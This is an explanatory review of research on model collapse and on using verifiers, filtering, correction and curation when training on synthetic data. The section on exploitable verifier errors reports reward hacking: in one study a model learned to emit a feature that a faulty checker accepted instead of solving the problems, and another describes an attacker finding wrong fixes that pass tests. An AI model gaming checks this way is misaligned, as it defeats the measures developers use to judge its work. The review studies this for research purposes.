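# Verification and curation as conditions for scaling on synthetic data

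## What goes wrong when models learn from model output, and what can a verifier add?

Synthetic data are training examples, or labels for examples, produced by a machine-learning model, called the generator. For instance, a language model can write a million arithmetic problems with worked solutions, and a developer can then train the same model or another one on them. Sometimes the resulting model is worse than the generator, or stops improving no matter how much synthetic data the developer adds. A loss of quality or diversity caused by training on model output is usually called model collapse. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have argued that the outcome depends on how developers process the output before training. A verifier, which can be a program, a person or another model, accepts or rejects synthetic examples at this stage.

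Developers want synthetic data mainly because human text is finite and model output is cheap. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also lists control over style, difficulty and coverage among the attractions of synthetic data. Much of the human text on the web is poor. Quality filters can discard as much as 90% of the raw text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), and some developers replace part of it with text that models have written or paraphrased. Synthetic text also gets into training sets by accident, when people publish it and the next web crawl picks it up, and early research on collapse was mostly concerned with this accidental use.

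### Losing the rare cases

The term "model collapse" comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated in 2023 and was later published in *Nature*. In July 2023, *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) described the same problem in image models. Both groups studied self-consuming loops, in which each model in a series trains on the previous model's output, with or without some real data mixed in.

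Models trained on model output can lose rare phrases because finite samples miss them. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 500 phrases (0.999 to the power 500). If it is absent, a model that estimates probabilities by counting gives it probability zero and never produces it, so a second model that sees only the first one's output cannot learn it. More phrases can disappear in each round, and they cannot return. Shumailov and colleagues show that a counting model in such a loop is certain to end up producing a single item forever. They use "early collapse" for the stage when the model is losing the tails of the distribution (its rare cases) and "late collapse" for the stage when its output bears little resemblance to the original.

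Sampling is the main source of error in their account, but the model and the training procedure also contribute. A model that is too simple fits poorly even with unlimited data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps puts probability in the empty space between them. The training procedure has its own biases. Each round keeps the errors of the previous one and adds new ones.

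A worked example makes the shrinkage concrete. Start with a Gaussian, the bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Draw n samples and fit a new Gaussian by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. Then discard the samples, draw n more from the new curve, and repeat. The fitted mean is the sample average x̄, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from x̄. That distance comes out slightly too small, because x̄ sits in the middle of the samples by construction and μ generally does not:

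$$\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 = \sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 + n(\bar{x}-\mu)^2$$

The left side has expected value nσ² and the last term has expected value σ², so the sum in the middle has expected value (n−1)σ². Dividing by n gives a fitted variance that is, on average, (n−1)/n times the true variance. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) derives this familiar downward bias as the first step of its analysis. With n = 100, the expected variance is multiplied by 0.99 each round, so after 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its starting value.

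The average overstates how much variance a typical run keeps. A few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull it up, while the median run has kept only about 13%. The bias also doesn't explain all of the loss. Dividing by n−1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) points out that the expected standard deviation still shrinks. The variance also still goes to zero with probability one, because each round multiplies it by a random factor. The factor averages one, but the product of many such factors drifts towards zero in nearly every run, while a vanishing share of runs with enormous variance keeps the mean constant.

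Collapse is slow when samples are plentiful. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the number of rounds before the Gaussian collapses grows roughly in proportion to the sample size n. For a model that counts words, a word with λ occurrences in the original corpus survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k), so a word that occurred 1,000 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. No one retrains a language model that many times on only its own output, so if sampling error in near-optimal estimators were the only cause of collapse, only rare words would be at risk.

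Real networks are not near-optimal estimators, and experiments with them show damage much sooner. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of face generators, each on the previous one's images, and within a few rounds a faint cross-hatching appeared across the faces. Sampling only near the generator's most typical outputs, a common practice, preserved image quality but made diversity disappear faster. The damage was milder in a text experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, who fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and then on successive generations of model output. As Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read the results in *Position*, the model's error on real text rose at first, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model.

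Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, found something that bears more directly on verification. They trained a small language model from scratch on 10,000 logical expressions, all of which evaluate to "true", and then ran the loop for 50 rounds. The share of correct expressions dropped by about 20% in the first round of output. It then climbed, and by round 6 every expression was correct. Diversity meanwhile fell until, at round 39, the model produced a single expression. A verifier that checked only for correctness would have accepted everything from round 6 onwards and noticed nothing. (The sampling settings somewhat favoured likely outputs, which speeds up the narrowing.)

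### How missing tails flatten a scaling law

Long loops are one worry. Another arises after a single round, and it concerns what more data can buy. A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as data, model size or computing power grows, and the simplest is a power law,

$$E(T) = A\,T^{-c}$$

where T is the number of training examples, and A and c are constants that researchers estimate from measurements. If c is 1/3, eight times as much data halves the error, and another eightfold increase halves it again. There is no plateau.

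Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, worked out what becomes of this law when the examples come from a generator. Their simplest model treats knowledge as a list of separate facts ranked by frequency, with the i-th fact turning up with probability proportional to i^(−β), a pattern that word frequencies roughly follow. The learner is a lookup table: it answers correctly on every fact it has seen and fails on the rest. On real data its error falls as T^(−(1−1/β)), so β = 3/2 gives the exponent 1/3. Now suppose the generator never produces any fact beyond rank k. Those facts have a total probability proportional to k^(−(β−1)), and no quantity of output contains them. Up to constant factors, the error becomes

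$$E(T) \approx T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta} + k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

More data shrinks the first term but does not change the second. The terms are equal at around T = k^β, which is about 32,000 examples when β = 3/2 and k = 1,000. Beyond that point, the generator mostly repeats facts that the learner already has.

Such a cut-off can come from a language model's sampling settings, many of which exclude the least likely next words. It also arises without deliberate exclusion, because the T₀ real examples used to train a generator include only the facts down to a rank of about T₀^(1/β). Substituting that rank for k turns the formula into T^(−c) + T₀^(−c), so the floor is the generator's own error, up to a constant factor. After n generations of models, each trained on the previous one's output, the floor is n times as high.

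The theorem's weak point is that a lookup table cannot generalise. A network that has seen enough examples may learn a rule that covers the ones it missed, and losing the tail then does less harm than the formula predicts. Still, Dohmatob and colleagues saw the curve level off in real networks. A transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that learned greatest common divisors from another transformer's answers learned fewer divisors than one trained on clean data. They also fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on model-written continuations of Wikipedia passages. The first generation of continuations was somewhat useful, and the second was markedly less so. The continuations were generated with settings that trim unlikely words, so the result partly reflects those settings.

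### What an accept or a reject can add

In all of these experiments, models are trained on unchecked output, whereas developers usually check output before training on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists grammar checkers, image classifiers, human annotators and language models acting as judges, and asks whether such checks explain why synthetic data works well in practice but badly in theory.

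It is easy to write down what screening does. If the generator produces an output y with probability p(y), and the verifier accepts it with probability a(y), then the accepted outputs follow the distribution

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,a(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,a(y')}$$

Rejecting bad outputs can greatly increase the share of good outputs that were rare in the generated data. However good the verifier is, an output y that the generator has no chance of producing, so that p(y) = 0, still has zero probability after filtering. Rejection alone therefore does not restore a missing tail of the distribution. At best, the next model generalises from the accepted examples to cases that the generator never produced.

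Dilution is common enough to matter. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024), a transformer proposed 50 candidate answers for each instance of a linear algebra problem, and in 60.4% of cases at least one was within 1% of the truth. The candidate that the model rated most probable was that accurate only 19.2% of the time, slightly less often than a single direct guess. The 60.4% is a ceiling, because picking the right candidate required knowing the true answer. The model's own confidence added nothing, so a useful verifier has to draw on other information.

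A verifier can take advantage of the fact that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, multiplying two proposed factors of a large number takes moments, while finding them may take years. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) notes that finding a language model's most likely response to a prompt is, in the worst case, computationally intractable, while computing the likelihood of a given response is easy. On this view, a model could even serve as its own verifier. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much verification helps using the generation-verification gap, which is the average score of a generator's answers after a verifier has reweighted them, minus the average score before. On school and competition mathematics, the gap was zero or negative for small models such as Llama-2 7B under nearly all methods of checking, even though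 those models got a fair number of answers right. Larger models did gain from checking themselves, but the gap closed after a handful of rounds. Whether judging is easier than producing therefore depends on the model and the task.

The other resource is outside information. Running generated code shows whether it works, which may be information the generator lacked, and a human rater or a stronger model can supply knowledge from elsewhere. In the setting of Yi and colleagues, the verifier conveys all of this through one yes-or-no decision per example. Each decision provides at most one bit, and less when the answer is predictable. A verifier that accepts 99% of examples supplies about 0.08 bits per decision. This adds up over millions of examples, but it is information about what the verifier accepts, so it includes the verifier's mistakes.

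Three papers from 2024 illustrate different ways to intervene on synthetic data. Filtering, which Feng and colleagues studied, accepts the examples that a verifier judges correct and rejects the rest. Correction changes an example to make it more likely under the true distribution, as Gillman and colleagues proposed in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*. Curation selects the outputs that people prefer, whether or not they are correct, and Ferbach and colleagues analysed it in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

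### What counts as success

Whether any of these methods works depends on the standard used to judge it, and researchers have used several. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications. Some concern rising error, others a distorted distribution, and one the declining value of extra data. They describe how two groups disagreed about an experiment in which the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues, who ran the experiment, called this collapse because the models had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reserved the word for error that grows without limit, so they took the plateau as evidence that collapse had not occurred.

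Training on synthetic data can have three outcomes that are worth distinguishing. The most modest is that the model doesn't get worse. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) divides this outcome further, separating a loop whose error settles somewhere above the first model's from a loop that ends at least as good as it began. The second outcome is beating the generator, which means that a model trained on the selected output makes fewer errors than the model that produced it. The third is continued improvement, which means that error keeps falling as synthetic data grow, with no floor. A model can beat its generator but hit a floor just below the generator's error, and a loop can be stable without improving the model at all.

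The title *Beyond Model Collapse: Scaling Up with Synthesized Data Requires Verification* makes a claim about continued improvement. But the collapse that Feng and colleagues report in their experiments is a model performing worse than the model that generated its training data, even when given more data. Evidence that a verifier prevents this collapse is not yet evidence that scaling will continue with a verifier, or that it could not continue without one.

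## How accurate must a verifier be?

A verifier can make many mistakes and still be accurate enough if most of the examples it keeps are correct, according to a theorem that Feng and colleagues published in June 2024 and presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

### The breakdown point

The theorem covers tasks with two possible labels, such as sorting email into spam and not spam. The generator error rate, p, is the share of synthetic labels that are wrong. The acceptance rates, φ and ψ, are the probabilities that the verifier keeps a correct example (φ) and a wrong one (ψ). An oracle verifier, which judges against the known truth, has φ = 1 and ψ = 0. Training without a verifier is the same as setting φ = ψ = 1. A new model then trains on whatever the verifier keeps. Feng and colleagues define the breakdown point as

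$$p^* = \frac{\varphi}{\varphi+\psi}$$

and prove that, as the number of examples grows without limit, the new model's accuracy goes to 100% if p is below p* and to 0% if p is above it. (Accuracy here means agreement with the best possible classifier, which itself makes mistakes when the two classes overlap.)

The formula comes from counting. Out of all the synthetic examples, a share (1−p)φ is correct and kept, and a share pψ is wrong and kept. The correct ones are in the majority when

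$$(1-p)\,\varphi > p\,\psi, \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad p < \frac{\varphi}{\varphi+\psi}$$

Accuracy can fall to zero because there are only two labels. If most of the kept labels are wrong, the model learns to give the wrong label every time. In a task with many possible answers, the wrong answers can differ from one another, so accuracy need not fall as far.

Suppose a generator gets 60% of its labels wrong and the verifier keeps 90% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 examples, 400 are correct, and the verifier keeps 360 of them. If it also keeps 30% of the 600 wrong examples, or 180, two-thirds of the kept data are correct. The breakdown point, the error rate above which training fails, is then 0.75, so training succeeds. If the verifier instead keeps 70% of the wrong examples, or 420, they outnumber the correct ones. The breakdown point drops to about 0.56, below the generator's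 error rate, and training fails.

The breakdown point depends only on the ratio of φ to ψ. A verifier that keeps 9% of correct examples and 3% of wrong ones also has a breakdown point of 0.75, although the developer must generate ten times as much data to keep the same amount. Without any verifier, the breakdown point is 0.5. The theorem therefore predicts perfect results from the unfiltered output of any generator that is right more than half the time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's title that scaling "requires verification".

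### What the theorem leaves out

That prediction depends on the strong assumption that all examples with the same true label are about equally similar to one another, so that only the numbers of right and wrong labels matter, not which examples are mislabeled. But real errors tend to cluster. A model that mishandles negative numbers may get nearly every such problem wrong, and generating more of its answers doesn't supply enough correct ones to outnumber the wrong ones. Yi and colleagues object that the theorem assumes "highly structured errors". In their own model, where the errors come from the generator's inaccuracy, performance changes smoothly with the quality of the verifier, without a sudden jump.

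The acceptance rates also depend on whether the verifier makes the same mistakes as the generator. In one version of the theorem, the verifier is a second classifier that keeps an example when it would have given the same label. A verifier identical to the generator would agree with every label, so φ and ψ would both be 1 and the filter would remove nothing, however accurate the two were. A verifier of the same accuracy that made different mistakes would catch many of the generator's errors.

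Feng and colleagues also ran simulations with limited data. With an oracle as the verifier, the new model did as well as one trained on true labels at every data size they tried. A weak verifier, whose decision boundary was tilted 15 degrees from the true one, worked best with about 10,000 examples. Adding more made the new model worse, which they call surprising. This is probably because the model's error is mostly random when the training set is small, and more data reduce that error, but with a large set the model copies the verifier's tilt more exactly.

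### Eigenvalues and news summaries

The first experiment with a real network used the linear algebra problems for which the generator often proposed a correct answer but could not pick it out. The task is to compute the five eigenvalues of a 5×5 symmetric matrix, which describe how the matrix stretches space, to within 1%. The generator was a small transformer trained on 200,000 solved examples. Its greedy answers, built by choosing the most likely next symbol at each step, were correct 20.2% of the time. Feng and colleagues filtered these answers with several verifiers. Each verifier kept every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones, so φ was 1 and only ψ varied between verifiers.

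Without filtering, a new model trained on 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the generator was trained on, did worse than the generator. Filtering with an oracle nearly doubled the accuracy. In their conference presentation, Feng and colleagues report that accuracy at a looser 2% tolerance rose from 67% to 95% after the oracle discarded about 80% of 12 million answers.

In between, the new model overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65. The paper describes this value as close to the generator's error rate, as the theorem would predict, but its own figures put the error rate at about 0.80. The generator was right 20.2% of the time, and the oracle discarded 80% of its answers. With φ = 1, a p* of 0.65 means that ψ is about 0.54, so the new model beat the generator even though only about 32% of the examples kept for training were correct.

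The task differs from the theorem in ways that could explain this. Many of the wrong answers are near misses (67% of greedy answers fall within 2%), which are still useful for training, whereas a wrong label in a two-label task trains the model toward the opposite answer. Beating the generator is also easier than reaching perfect accuracy. The experiment does support the ranking, since verifiers with a higher p* gave better models at every data size. But because φ never changed, any sensible measure of quality would have ranked these verifiers in the same order.

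Selected data did not help every model trained on them. In a further test, a new model trained on a million examples selected by rejection sampling reached 72.1% at the 2% tolerance. The generator fell from 66% to 61.8% after further training on those examples, and a stronger model fell from 93% to 82.1%.

The second experiment used news summaries, which do not divide sharply into correct and wrong. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise the whole collection. They scored each summary from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the professional one, and adapted p, φ and ψ to use these scores. An oracle ranked the synthetic summaries by this overlap. Llama-2 and a fine-tuned Llama-3, which writes better summaries, each ranked them by how predictable it found the text.

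Training on the oracle's best 12.5% of the synthetic summaries produced a better model than training on all the human summaries. But the oracle needed the human summaries to rank the synthetic ones. Training on Llama-2's own selection produced a model that beat the generator, while training on Llama-3's selection did about as well as training on a random one.

Llama-3 failed as a verifier because writing well and recognising another model's good work are different skills. It selected text that it could predict easily, but predictability was a poor guide to which of Llama-2's summaries were close to the human ones. Llama-2 tended to select examples that were easy to learn from. It was also choosing among articles, most of which were new to it, whereas the model in the eigenvalue task could only choose among answers for a given matrix. Some of Llama-2's gain may therefore come from the new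 articles rather than from accurate selection.

This is the best evidence for p* as a practical guide. Developers can compute it on a labelled sample before training, and here it was correctly lower for the stronger model, which was the poorer verifier. But p* fails again as a threshold. The generator's average score was below 0.345, so its error rate was above 0.65, while random selection has a p* of only 0.5. Under the theorem, random selection should have failed completely, yet with enough data it nearly matched the generator.

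### When a stricter filter makes things worse

Making a filter stricter to keep out wrong examples can make the model worse, even when the verifier is an oracle, as Sheen and Zhou (2026) show in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*. Their model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d features, with weights first estimated from n real examples. It then answers m new questions, adding random noise of size σ̃ to each answer, much as language models sample their answers with some randomness. The oracle keeps an answer if it is within a distance δ of the truth. The model then re-estimates s of its weights from the kept answers and leaves the others frozen, as many low-compute fine-tuning methods do.

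When the noise is larger than the model's initial errors and the filter is tight, the part of the final error that comes from randomness in the kept answers is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{s\,\tilde{\sigma}}{m}\left(\delta + \frac{d-s}{n\,\delta}\right)$$

The first term shrinks as the filter gets stricter, because the kept answers are more accurate. The second grows because fewer answers pass, and the errors in the frozen weights add noise that only a larger sample can average out. The sum is smallest when δ is about √((d−s)/n). With 20 features, 10 of them frozen, and 2,000 real examples, the best δ is about 0.07, and halving it increases the sum by a quarter. If the model updates all its weights, the second term disappears.

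A strict verifier has another drawback when the generator adds little noise. It mostly passes answers to questions that the model already handles well, so the model has little to learn from them.

Sheen and Zhou found the same pattern when they trained a linear model to predict how similar people would rate two sentences. They started from 2,048 human ratings, generated 32,000 synthetic ones and tried 11 thresholds for accepting them. The verifier was imperfect because the human ratings are noisy. An intermediate threshold gave the lowest error, whether they updated all the model's weights or half of them. When they fixed the number of accepted examples at 3,048, a strict threshold did best. This suggests that the strict filters did harm mainly by discarding too much data. If so, a developer who can generate more data cheaply can use a stricter filter.

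### A lower bar in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a verifier differently. The model samples several answers to a question, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find that the model learns whenever φ is greater than ψ, even if most accepted answers are wrong. Common RLVR algorithms compare each answer's score with the average for its group. Correct answers score φ on average and wrong ones score ψ, so the correct answers come out ahead whenever φ is larger. If p is now the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly, then in the simplest case it changes over time according to

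$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{\varphi-\psi}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the scores. The sign of φ − ψ decides whether errors become rarer or more common.

The model in the earlier failing example, with φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.7, would still learn under this rule. Filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by φ/ψ, which here raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 46%. That is short of the majority that the two-label theorem requires after a single filtering, but RLVR repeats the small improvement many times. Learning is slow, however. Rad and colleagues estimate that a difference of 0.5 between φ and ψ doubles the number of training steps, so a difference of 0.2 would multiply it by about five.

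The equation also shows that RLVR makes no progress if p is exactly 1, because the model never samples a correct answer for the verifier to reward.

Rad and colleagues tested the rule by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly corrupting the test verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of held-out problems before this training. The table also lists the breakdown point for each verifier.

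| φ | ψ | φ − ψ | p* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.59 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.45 | 0.16% |

The model learned in the second and fourth rows even though its initial error rate, about 0.87, was above the breakdown point. The φ − ψ rule doesn't fully explain the results either. By that rule, the two verifiers with a difference of 0.3 should be equally good, but accepting wrong programs did more damage than rejecting correct ones.

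The theory also predicts that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training. The experiment can't confirm this, because it ended after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind. Many developers penalise a model for drifting far from its starting point, and with that penalty the final accuracy does depend on φ − ψ.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

The errors in that experiment were random, so the model could not learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in RLVR and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong acceptances that a model can learn to trigger can make progress stall or collapse. For example, when Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the verdicts on 40% of questions, which gives a φ − ψ of only 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set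 of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean verdicts. But random errors can also cause collapse, as happened with Llama-3.1-8B when they flipped the verdicts on only 30% of questions.

Exploitable errors can do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a certain surface feature. The model learned to produce the feature instead of solving the problems, and its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. With a different feature, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing the feature only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

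A low error rate at the start therefore gives little protection. If 1% of wrong answers contain such a feature and the checker makes no other mistakes, ψ is 0.01 and p* is about 0.99. RLVR then makes those answers more common, so ψ rises towards 1. A single round of filtering carries less risk. If a fifth of all answers pass, a feature found in 1% of all answers can appear in at most 5% of the kept data.

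Real verifiers make different kinds of errors. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from Cai and colleagues (2025) for two verifiers on MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a p* of about 0.71. In programming, Rajan (2026) built an automated attacker and ran it on tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. On 28.5% of those tasks, it found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

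The training evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model use one from the Qwen family, and these models can improve for reasons unrelated to the verifier. When Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems.

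A verifier's error rates also depend on the generator and on the difficulty of the question. Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied verifiers that have no reference answer. As the generator got stronger, the share of its wrong answers that the verifiers caught fell from 68% to 17%, so ψ rose from 0.32 to 0.83, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are more plausible. The verifiers also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, where correct answers are scarcest, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

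## What happens when selected or corrected output is fed back again and again?

A developer who filters synthetic data once can test the new model and stop. In a self-consuming loop, a small bias in how the developer corrects or selects the data affects the data again in every round. The final result then depends less on the first model than on what the corrector, the verifier or the users treat as ideal.

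### Correction with outside knowledge

In *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024) studied a loop that keeps the original real data in every round. The current model generates λ synthetic examples for each real one, a corrector alters them, and the model trains further on the mixture. The number λ is the synthetic ratio.

In their theory, the corrector acts on the model's whole output distribution. If the model produces x with probability p(x), the corrected data follow

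$$\pi_\gamma p(x) = \frac{p(x) + \gamma\, p^{\text{best}}(x)}{1+\gamma}$$

where p^best is the best model that the chosen type of network can represent and γ is the correction strength. With γ = 0 the data stay as they are. With γ = 1, half of them in effect come from the best model, and as γ grows, nearly all of them do.

If the first model is close enough to the best one, the distance between the model's parameters θ and the best parameters θ* after t rounds is, with high probability, at most

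$$\|\theta_t-\theta^*\| \le \left(\frac{\rho(\lambda)}{1+\gamma}\right)^{t}\|\theta_0-\theta^*\| + \tau\sum_{i=0}^{t}\left(\frac{\rho(\lambda)}{1+\gamma}\right)^{i}$$

The first term is what remains of the initial error. The second is the sum of the new errors, each of size τ, from finite data and imperfect training. The quantity ρ(λ) grows with the synthetic ratio and with the distance between the best model and the truth. If that distance is close to zero, ρ(λ) is λ/(1−λ).

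For such a near-perfect model class with λ = 0.4 and no correction, the initial error is multiplied by 0.67 each round, so 1.7% of it remains after ten rounds. With correction at γ = 1, the multiplier is 0.33 and 0.002% remains. New errors also accumulate to only about 1.5τ, instead of 3τ without correction.

The bound holds only while the factor is below 1, which here means λ < (1+γ)/(2+γ). Without correction (γ = 0), λ must be below 1/2, so synthetic data must make up less than a third of the mixture. Here Gillman and colleagues recover the earlier stability result of Bertrand and colleagues in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*. As correction gets stronger, the limit on λ approaches 1, which would make synthetic data half of the mixture.

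These figures probably overstate what correction adds, because they compare upper bounds and not actual errors. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, found a tighter bound for the uncorrected loop. With a near-perfect model class its factor is λ/(1+λ), which is 0.29 at λ = 0.4. That is already better than the factor of 0.33 for the corrected loop, and it stays below 1 however large λ becomes. (Their proof ignores sampling error, so it doesn't remove the losses that come from finite data.)

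A more basic weakness of the theory is that the ideal corrector already contains the best model, p^best. A developer who could mix p^best into the training data could sample from it directly and would not need a loop.

A practical corrector has to get its information from somewhere else. In a small test on handwritten digits, Gillman and colleagues sorted the real images of each digit into 16 clusters and replaced every synthetic image with the nearest cluster centre. After 50 rounds at λ = 1.5, the uncorrected loop produced many illegible digits and the corrected loop did not. But this corrector mostly feeds the real data back in, because it reduces the synthetic images to at most 160 different ones, each an average of real images.

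Their main experiment is more convincing because the corrector adds knowledge that is only implicit in the training data. The generator turns a text description into a sequence of human poses and often breaks the laws of physics, for example by letting a foot sink through the floor. Gillman and colleagues had a simulated humanoid imitate each motion as closely as a physics simulator allowed, then trained the next model on the imitations. They ran 50 rounds with 64 real examples and λ = 1, and another 50 with 2,794 real examples and λ = 0.25.

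With 64 examples, the uncorrected loop collapsed. Its motions drifted away from real ones, and their match to the text descriptions did not improve. With 2,794 examples, the damage was milder. The corrected loop did better in both tests, including at λ = 1, where the theorem's guarantee does not apply. However, a control model that kept training on the real data alone did about as well as the corrected loop after many rounds. Correction made the synthetic data mostly harmless, but these tests don't show that adding the data helped.

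### Filtering towards what the verifier believes

A filter needs no access to the best model, but when filtering is repeated, later models take on the verifier's bias. Yi and colleagues (ICLR 2026) analysed this for a weighted-sum model like Sheen and Zhou's, which learns its weights from real data and then generates noisy answers to new questions. The verifier has its own estimate of the weights, θ_c, which may be wrong, and accepts an answer if it is close enough to what θ_c predicts. The next model trains only on the accepted answers. Verifier bias is the distance between θ_c and the true weights.

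Because the verifier rejects answers that are far from its own predictions, the accepted ones lie, on average, between the model's predictions and the verifier's. Each new model therefore moves towards θ_c. Yi and colleagues prove that after k rounds

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta_k-\theta_c\|^2 \le \kappa^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta_0-\theta_c\|^2 + \text{sampling noise}$$

for some constant κ below 1. The noise disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, and the model then converges to θ_c. A stricter verifier speeds this up without changing the destination.

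Early progress can reverse. Suppose the true value of a weight is 10, the first model estimates 8, the verifier estimates 11, and each round halves the gap between the model and the verifier. The model's estimates are then 8, 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81, approaching 11. The error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then climbs back towards 1. The final model is still better than the first, but stopping after two rounds would have produced a much better one.

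A model trained on little real data can miss the truth in any direction, and the filter pulls all the possible estimates towards the same point, so the early gains don't depend on one lucky estimate. Filtering reduces the variance of the estimate but adds the verifier's bias. When real data are scarce and the bias is small, the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias. When the first model is already more accurate than the verifier, filtering makes it worse in the long run.

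Even an unbiased verifier needs many rounds, because the answers accepted in a single round still partly reflect the first model's error. Unlimited synthetic data remove only the sampling noise from that round. The breakdown point result is more optimistic, since under it a good enough verifier and enough data lead to perfect accuracy in one round.

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on only 500 real images and a verifier on all 60,000. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic, and retrained the generator on those. They measured quality by FID, which is lower when generated images are closer to real ones. The best retrained generator scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the generator got much worse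 over the rounds. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the gains stopped early or turned into losses.

Filtering evidently gave the generator much of what the verifier had learned from 120 times as many images. That is useful when the verifier is a person, or a model whose training data the developer doesn't have. In this experiment, though, the developer could have got a better generator by training it on the verifier's data. Yi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to the narrow range of the first generator's images and partly to the verifier, which rejected too many images in styles that were hard to generate.

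Yi and colleagues also ran 15 rounds of news summarisation with SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. As in the experiment by Feng and colleagues, an oracle kept the 12.5% of summaries that overlapped most with the human-written ones. Scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while an unfiltered loop stayed near its starting score. They see this as support for their theory, but verifier bias is an unlikely reason for the plateau because the oracle judged summaries by the same measure as the final test. A more likely reason is the limited range of summaries the model could produce.

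### Curation and the loss of diversity

Curation often happens without any plan to train a model. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four images for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset, collects the enlarged images. Ferbach and colleagues asked what happens when models are repeatedly trained on output selected this way.

They assume that the user sees K outputs, x₁ to x_K, and picks the k-th with probability

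$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

where the reward r(x) measures how much users like x. The next model learns the distribution of the picks. When K is large, this multiplies the probability of each output by e^{r(x)}, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. After t rounds,

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

For example, suppose a model produces two outputs equally often, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The output with reward 1 makes up 73% of the total after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. The increase is slower when K, the number of options per choice, is small, because one round can multiply a probability by at most K. With K = 4, the share after the first round is 68%.

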